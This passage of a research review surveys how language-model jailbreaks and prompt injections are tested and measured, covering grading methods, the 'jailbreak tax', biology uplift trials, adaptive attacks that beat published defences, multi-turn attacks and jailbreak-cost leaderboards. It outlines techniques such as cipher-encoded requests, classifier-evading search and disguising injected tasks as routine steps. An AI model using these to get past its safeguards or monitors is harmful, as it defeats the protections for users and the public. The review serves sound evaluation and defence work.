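In one of the team's cases, a service that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. The developers updated the tool and cut it off from the network. A test of the AI model alone would have missed this flaw. Because it was a known type of software flaw with a known remedy, the usual methods for ranking software flaws suit it much better than they suit a jailbreak.

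Another operation combined both kinds of weakness. The testers used handwritten prompts to discover the names of internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make the model write a program that called those functions. The program extracted private user data when they ran it. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to look for old and new kinds of weakness together, because attacks on the whole system often work best.

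They also say that if a language model receives material from an untrusted source, designers must assume it could produce any output, including any private information in its input. This worst-case assumption is close to Carlini and colleagues' position, although it comes from a team that favours simple, realistic attacks.

### Choosing what to test

*Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) gives the view of practitioners, most of them at IBM Research, who test generative AI on a limited budget. It says testers should concentrate on attacks that are likely, severe and easy to carry out. Both this paper and the one by Microsoft's team cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers prefer simple methods, so the agreement between the three papers is weaker evidence than it looks.

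Rawat and colleagues argue that success rates can misrepresent risk. An academic test may count a jailbreak as successful if a model agrees to write malicious software, even if the code is harmless nonsense. A high success rate for specialised attacks can also mislead if the product's users are unlikely ever to try them. Like Wang and colleagues, they judge harm in the context of the product, since a question about bomb-making may be malicious in a general chatbot but relevant in one built for a defence organisation.

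Rawat and colleagues also tested several filters for malicious prompts, using up to 200 examples from each of 19 datasets. Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, caught 98 per cent of the prompts in a set of harmful requests but only 3 per cent in a set of jailbreak prompts, so a team's choice of dataset could make the same filter look excellent or useless. Rawat and colleagues suggest focusing on the attack styles that appear in production and on how those styles may develop, based on research. But a product's logs mainly help with attacks that someone has recognised, and they accept that testers must still evaluate unlikely but severe events, for legal and ethical reasons.

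Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft first ask what harm a product could do where people use it, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model used as a creative writing aid. The model's abilities matter too. A small model that can't read a certain encoding can't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for that attack would probably waste time.

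The chance of an attempt was the hardest term to fill in for the online shop's payment records. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating it by comparing what the attacker would gain with the money, time and skill the attack would take. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. The estimate is easiest for criminals who want money and much harder for attackers motivated by revenge or politics.

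Red teams' reports also depend on their assignments. Microsoft's team concentrated on application security in 2021 and later tested more often for harmful content, so a rise in findings of harmful content may partly reflect this change in focus. The team tests its own company's products, and its paper presents five cases from more than 80 operations without a tally of how often each method failed. Such a report could omit a common weakness because no client asked about it.

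Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers used simple methods because jailbreaking most models took few resources at the time, so the finding may not hold as defenses improve. Defenders try to make an attack require more resources than the attacker stands to gain. Where they succeed, some attackers will give up, but those with more to gain may turn to the elaborate methods that practitioners had rarely seen. A team testing a well-defended model therefore has more reason to try such methods than Microsoft's team had with most of its products.

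## Experiments on whether a jailbreak gives an attacker usable help

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing and still leave the attacker with nothing useful. The answer may be too vague to follow, wrong in ways the attacker can't detect, or available to anyone with a search engine. Elaborate jailbreaks that hide a request from a filter can also make the request harder for the model to interpret.

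Researchers have measured a jailbreak's usefulness in four increasingly demanding ways: whether the model complies, whether its answer is correct, whether it can complete a task by itself, and whether a person can complete a task with its help.

### How early grading overstated success

Many early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the model did not refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) re-examined a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The jailbreak's developers had claimed a 43 per cent success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 and printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full answers, and found that most were empty or incoherent and that the bomb answer contained nothing anyone could act on.

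The test requests were also often repetitive or unanswerable. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions. A request in another set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any.

Souly and colleagues wrote and collected 313 better requests, all of which the major developers' models refused, and had a second language model grade the answers. The grader decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

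score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore gets an overall score of zero, and so does a willing answer with no specific or convincing content.

To compare this grader with older ones, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 1. One older grader based on a language model scored them 0.21 too high. The new grader was only 0.01 too high, about the same as HarmBench, a grader other researchers released around the same time. The phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively (−0.39) with the human ranking.

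The new grader gave most of 37 jailbreaks low scores against three safety-trained models. But an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. That average is probably slightly inflated, because choosing the highest of 37 scores favors answers the grader overrated. Still, the models could be easy to exploit even though most of the jailbreaks were weak.

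Grading is still a problem in 2026. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translation into less common languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a keyword search, but only 2.7 per cent according to a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. Graders based on language models can also be too generous. A manual check in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that graders using GPT-4 overestimated success by 27 per cent on average. One source of error is that an answer can be full of toxic language without doing what the user asked (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026).

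Tests can understate the danger as well. Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request 100 times with no jailbreak, and the success rate was 50 per cent under the stricter grader. Sending each request only once would miss most of these successes, although grading 100 answers per request also leaves more room for grading mistakes.

Some requests have a harmless version that is just as useful to the attacker. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) cite a StrongREJECT request for a program that automatically posts hate speech on social media. If a jailbreak deletes the word "hate", the model will write the program, and no developer would object. The jailbreak gave the attacker no extra help, since anyone could have made the harmless request. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore assembled 179 requests about weapons that have no legitimate use. They report that many jailbreaks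 that look very effective on other sets were much less helpful on this one, but their announcement gives no figures.

StrongREJECT's designers picked requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so that publishing the answers would not spread dangerous knowledge. A perfect score therefore shows that the model gave a good answer, but not that the attacker gained anything.

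### Accuracy lost under a jailbreak

A paid rater can say whether a bomb design sounds convincing, but usually not whether it would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by banning harmless subjects. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about maths or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers against a key. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

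jailbreak tax = (accuracy before the ban − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before the ban

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, which keeps the quality of the answers separate from the success rate.

Before it was made to refuse maths questions, a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school maths problems. The jailbreak that reduced accuracy most, PAIR, uses a second model to keep rewriting a request until the first one answers. It removed up to 91 per cent of the original accuracy, leaving about 8 correct answers in every 100. Two other methods, retraining the model and showing it many examples of compliance, reduced accuracy little or not at all.

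Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between a jailbreak's tax and its success rate, so the success rate is a poor guide to which jailbreak is most useful. On the same maths problems, a jailbreak that worked only one time in five but didn't reduce accuracy would yield about 19 correct answers per 100 questions, more than twice as many as one that always worked at a 91 per cent tax. With the first jailbreak, the attacker would also know which attempts had failed, because refusals are easier to recognise than wrong answers.

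The tax is harder to interpret on multiple-choice tests. The same Llama model scored 79.2 per cent on four-option biology questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. A tax of 68 per cent would therefore reduce the model's score to what it would get by guessing.

An artificial ban might behave differently from real safety training, so Nikolić and colleagues also reworded maths problems to be about bombs, drug trafficking and similar subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 92.8 per cent of them. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but its accuracy was up to 26 per cent lower than on the same problems reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions.

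*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported much smaller capability losses for stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and five came from expert red teams at the British and American government AI institutes. The other eight were already public. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request with a cipher.

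Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, and the strongest, Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
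|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning plans | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent. Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from the cloning questions, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. On the other four sets it lost an average of about 3.5 per cent.

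### Why the newer result differs

The choice of jailbreaks explains part of the difference. The largest losses in 2025 came from methods that use a second model to rewrite the request, and Zhu and colleagues included none of these. Their jailbreaks insert the question into a fixed template, often after encoding it, so a model that can decode the text can recover the original question.

Lost details may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger Llama models, since a better model can decode a cipher but cannot restore a detail that a rewrite has dropped. But lost details are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one rewriting method had instructions to keep the core of the question unchanged and still reduced accuracy on the hardest maths problems by more than 40 per cent.

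The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues used the same 28 jailbreaks on every model, so the choice of jailbreaks cannot explain why Opus 4.6 lost so much less accuracy than Haiku 4.5. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy was closely tied to whether the model had decoded the question. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

They also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best, which gives the attacker more credit than a single attempt would. A real attacker has no answer key for weapons questions but could find a good way of asking by practising on harmless ones.

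The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that jailbreaks made small models perform worse: Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 per cent of its performance in the first, and Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent on average in the second. The 2025 study had also already found jailbreaks that barely reduced performance. An attacker can choose whichever working jailbreak reduces performance least, so the average loss across all jailbreaks is a poor measure of the danger.

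If a model is behind a classifier, that jailbreak also has to get past the classifier, and most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current ones. Some complicated ciphers got past them more than half the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which a program searches for text that misleads the classifier and adds it to the request. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got through 92 to 100 per cent of the time, and it reduced accuracy on the harmless questions by less than 5 per cent.

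Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe should not count on jailbreaks to degrade its answers. Their evidence supports this for the Claude models they tested, if drops in answer quality on harmless questions predict drops on harmful ones. One strong jailbreak that doesn't degrade answers is enough to defeat such a safety argument, even if most jailbreaks do.

Accuracy alone doesn't measure capability gain, which some rating schemes score separately. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets, so jailbreaking the stronger model could be worthwhile even for someone with free use of the weaker one. Testers can easily check for capability gain by giving weaker models the same request. This comparison became important in the dispute over a June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

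### From correct answers to completed tasks

Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than completing a piece of work. Zhu and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the difference with 30 open-ended biology tasks. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which could search the web and delegate work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered the model's score by an average of 40 per cent, with losses ranging from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent.

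The ciphers were harder to use here because the model had to keep writing in cipher to avoid alerting a monitor. It often slipped back into plain English, which a real monitor would probably have caught. But the researchers had only adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a determined attacker might find a version that does less damage.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models without a jailbreak on tasks that combine biology and programming, and reports that the leading ones match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory check, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a robot procedure that joined pieces of DNA. The benchmark's results leave out every task that a model refused, so they describe what an attacker could get from a model with no safeguards.

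If the harm happens entirely on a computer, a model that can complete the task by itself may be all the attacker needs. Biological work still requires a person to do it by hand or operate a robot.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. Access to models raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The novices with models did no better on long written answers about virology.

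### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The trial therefore came close to measuring the help available after a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact.

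The participants worked 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using language models but no instruction in laboratory methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence of tasks was keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a laboratory virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Together with two supporting tasks, these stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

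Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 per cent, access to models might have cut completion to under 2 per cent or raised it to about 17 per cent.

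The trial does rule out a large absolute gain under these conditions. If access to models had added 15 percentage points, about 17 people in that group should have finished, but only four did. A doubling remains possible, because it would have meant only about five extra completions. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and so few people finished that the trial lost most of its ability to detect a difference. They calculate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that access had no effect.

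The individual tasks provide more evidence than the nine completions. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimate makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but it deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. The upper limit applies to the average over tasks, so the effect on a single task could be larger.

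Participants often struggled to get good help from the language models. The models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and 40 per cent of the people with access to them never uploaded a picture for advice. Participants with and without access both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more heavily did no better at the cell task, so more practice might not have helped much.

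The trial may overstate the danger outside the laboratory, because participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the stages they practised into one project. It may also understate the danger, because newer models or more experienced users could do better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with the study of computer tasks and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both results fit that explanation, but the studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the physical work may not account for the whole difference in results.

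Before they knew the result, experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted completion rates of 12 per cent with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. They also expected risk to rise proportionally less than laboratory skill, predicting that a fivefold gain in skill in a later trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

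### What each measure costs

The cost of these tests limits how often anyone can run them.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The model did not refuse | A search for refusal phrases, at almost no cost |
| Correct content | The answer is specific and accurate | Under $1 for automatic grading, $2,500 for human ratings, or up to millions of dollars for a new set of expert questions |
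| Task completed by the model | The model can do the work without a skilled user | Realistic tasks, tools and a way to check the results, plus a robot for physical work |
| Task completed by a person | Access to the model makes someone more capable than they were without it | $1.9 million and four people for more than a year |

Souly and colleagues ran a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes, and the price for automatic grading is what they paid for that run. They spent $2,500 on human ratings, or just under $2 per answer.

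The figure for the trial's cost comes from a post by one of its researchers, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The researcher argues that staff and time are bigger obstacles than money. He or she estimates that the virology questions used by Zhu and colleagues cost $0.4 million to develop, and that LAB-Bench, which includes their protocol and cloning questions, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse such questions on every new model, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so a high score is weak evidence that a model gives an attacker usable help. A trial takes so long that its results describe older models, and four new leading models came out during this trial.

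Red teams can use the measures that take little time or money to decide which jailbreaks to study further. If a jailbreak produces only wrong answers, they can dismiss it without a laboratory experiment. The safeguard it got past may still be weak, because another jailbreak might get past it without making the answers wrong.

METR's post suggests running perhaps two trials a year to check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Developers would keep using those tests for each release and tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed that the model gave too much help. The post warns that this works only if a developer can correct a model after release, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

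## Experiments that vary the attacker's effort

A jailbreak that doesn't degrade a model's answers is dangerous only if attackers can find it. Their chances depend on how many attempts they make, how skilled they are and whether they adapt to the defence they face. Several research groups have varied one of these factors and measured the effect. Most report an attack success rate, which can rise from almost zero to almost 100 per cent against the same system.

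### What an attack success rate counts

In jailbreak research, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually got answered, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The tester decides how many attacks to allow per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are unsound because the two rates were measured with different numbers of attacks allowed.

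One of their examples is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, scored 89 per cent. An established method, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, scored 31 per cent. But they generated only one answer to each request with the established method, while with their own they generated 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring program pick the most promising one.

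Repetition alone can produce a gap of this size. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a request with a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 392 attempts will succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time.

A tester can't use this formula to convert a published single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate, because some requests are much more likely to be answered than others. In an invented example, model A has a 5 per cent chance of answering any harmful request each time someone sends it. Model B always answers the same tenth of harmful requests and never answers the rest.

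| Model | One attempt per request | 50 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 92% |
| B | 10% | 10% |

Model B looks twice as vulnerable in the first test but far safer in the second. Which test to use depends on the threat model. A single attempt approximates an attacker who gives up after a refusal, while 50 attempts approximate one who can keep trying without losing their account.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the Llama 2 experiment. Under most settings, a single attempt succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Settings with more randomness barely changed that average but gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had none, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose sharply.

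They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers very random. The model answered 83 per cent of the requests at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on the same model and many scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different graders, so the 5-point difference means little. Still, a jailbreak that does no better than sending the plain request 50 times is not worth the attacker's effort.

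Equal numbers of attempts are not enough to make two rates comparable. The requests have to be harmful, and some of Chu and colleagues' were not: one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in their political category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. The grader must also make the same kinds of mistakes on both systems. For a single attempt per request:

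measured rate = (share of successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. On the first, the grader catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures, which gives 46 per cent. The first model appears much less safe, even though the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on both.

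### Attacks adapted to the defence

Attackers can also put their effort into studying the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) redesigned their attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Carlini had led the 2019 guide that called for adaptive attacks on image classifiers.

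Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or against general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack. One calculated gradients, another trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for successes, and the third had a language model propose variations on the most promising attacks so far. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

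| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt that stresses the user's task or forbids harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
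| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

By comparison, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these results, because they tested each defence using its developer's own procedure, and these procedures differ.

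Someone who favours realistic testing could object that these attackers had unusual advantages. They had plenty of computing power, and when attacking the filters they could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all and did not try to measure how hard it was, so the rates don't show how much effort a criminal would need.

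Two of the results weaken that objection. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and flags an attack if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about this check and 95 per cent with it, so secrecy gave only a little protection. The human competitors also had limited information about the systems, and they got past every defence they faced.

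On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants succeeded in 100 per cent of cases and the automated search in 69 per cent. But a case counted as a human success if any one of several hundred people solved it, which is another way of allowing 392 attempts. The 100 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often a typical participant would succeed.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the user's request required, so a filter couldn't block them without also blocking many ordinary messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. A developer could reasonably count that benefit when deciding what to repair first, but could not rely on it when certifying a product.

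### One message or a conversation

An attacker can adapt without a program or any knowledge of the defence, by rephrasing a refused request or approaching it more gradually. Cisco compared this method with single-message attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

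Cisco sent about 30,000 single messages and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | – | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models | low single digits | 11–16% |
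| Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two tests. These results support Wang and colleagues' advice to favour long conversations, but not for every model. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversations of all 15 models. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have ranked it well below models that were easier to break in a conversation.

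Settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. When Cisco switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the conversation rate fell by more than 40 points. Cisco found no mention of this kind of difference in public benchmarks or developers' documentation.

The rates are weak evidence about severe harm. In the single-message tests, attacks most often succeeded at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and a model that swears on request is a less serious problem than one that helps with a weapon. Companies also usually add their own filters to these models. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told Help Net Security that such filters reduce the risk but don't remove it.

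### A leaderboard for dangerous requests

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, restricted its tests to more serious requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one of these five domains.

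The team built the attacks from 67 components, such as a role for the model to play, a way of encoding the request or a scripted follow-up message. Most came from publications, code repositories and online forums, and a few were FAR.AI's own. The team adapted the public components instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. A program then assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

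To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept only those that worked on at least half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and after that on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
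| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal on the two weaker models, from 6.3 to 77 per cent for Grok and from 1.8 to 46 per cent for Gemini. But the expert mostly used the same weak points more efficiently. Random and expert attacks did best in the same domains, so random search was a good guide to where these two models needed repair, though it greatly understated how easily a skilled person could break them.

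A newer version of a model was not always safer. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Grok 4.5 also answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests without any jailbreak when the testers sent each one ten times.

The ranking is more reliable than the prices. FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. If many of these are near-copies, an attacker may have to search longer for the first one. A second calculation, which allows for this and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. It leaves out biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

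Those figures are for an attacker who discards poor candidates after a quick trial. If the attacker tests every candidate in full, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, but the minimum for the two unbroken models is $14,200 either way. Quick trials would presumably save money against those models too, so the more than hundredfold gap that FAR.AI emphasises is uncertain.

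FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This goes beyond the full report, which lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The universal jailbreaks that random search found also tended to work in a single domain. The announcement gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks, compared with $206 in the second calculation.

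Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that nobody should treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair objection to the counts, since the leaderboard gives every universal jailbreak the same weight, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or gave the attacker anything new. But all the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and outside specialists had reviewed the technical half of them. Differences in severity could make the 231 jailbreaks less alarming, but they don't explain why the same attacks produced none in two competing models.

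### What zero successes in 1,000 attempts can show

The two zeros in the table do not mean that no universal jailbreak exists. Let *p* be the share of universal jailbreaks among the attacks that FAR.AI's program could have assembled, each weighted by its chance of being drawn. The probability that 1,000 independent draws all miss them is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

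*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.3 per cent of these random attacks are universal jailbreaks against the model. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if all combinations were equally likely to be drawn, a success rate of 0.3 per cent could still mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The upper limit is also much higher for any single strategy. The program divided its draws evenly among 23 basic strategies, so each got about 43 attacks, and 43 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 7 per cent.

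The minimum cost of $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. If 0.3 per cent of attacks work, an attacker needs an average of about 330 attempts to find one, though about one in four attackers would succeed within the first 100.

A limit like this can't be inferred from the 500 expert attacks, because a person chose them and they are not a random sample. The limit also doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which FAR.AI left out because they cost too much to run at this scale. One such attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past Anthropic's classifiers in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

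Errors by the automatic grader also cast doubt on the results. When five members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. By the formula for grader error, a jailbreak that works on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67 per cent.

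The real effect is probably smaller. Ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 passed the threshold, which suggests that the grader misses fewer of the full, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. The biology estimate is also based on only 60 successful answers. And the biology safeguards may be better. Gemini's system blocked at least 97 per cent of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of the plain requests about cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed some jailbreaks and argue that this doesn't affect the ranking. For the two models with zeros, however, the hand check can't show whether the grader missed successes, because the 200 answers it included from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real successes.

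### Hours of expert work

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, as the contest to disguise phishing pages showed, so some testers report how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, presented such figures in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. He reported that every leading system could still be broken, but the time it took ranged from minutes to hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

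More capable models were not much harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies credits the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. That fits FAR.AI's finding that models released within months of each other could differ so much in resistance.

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing a new generation of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

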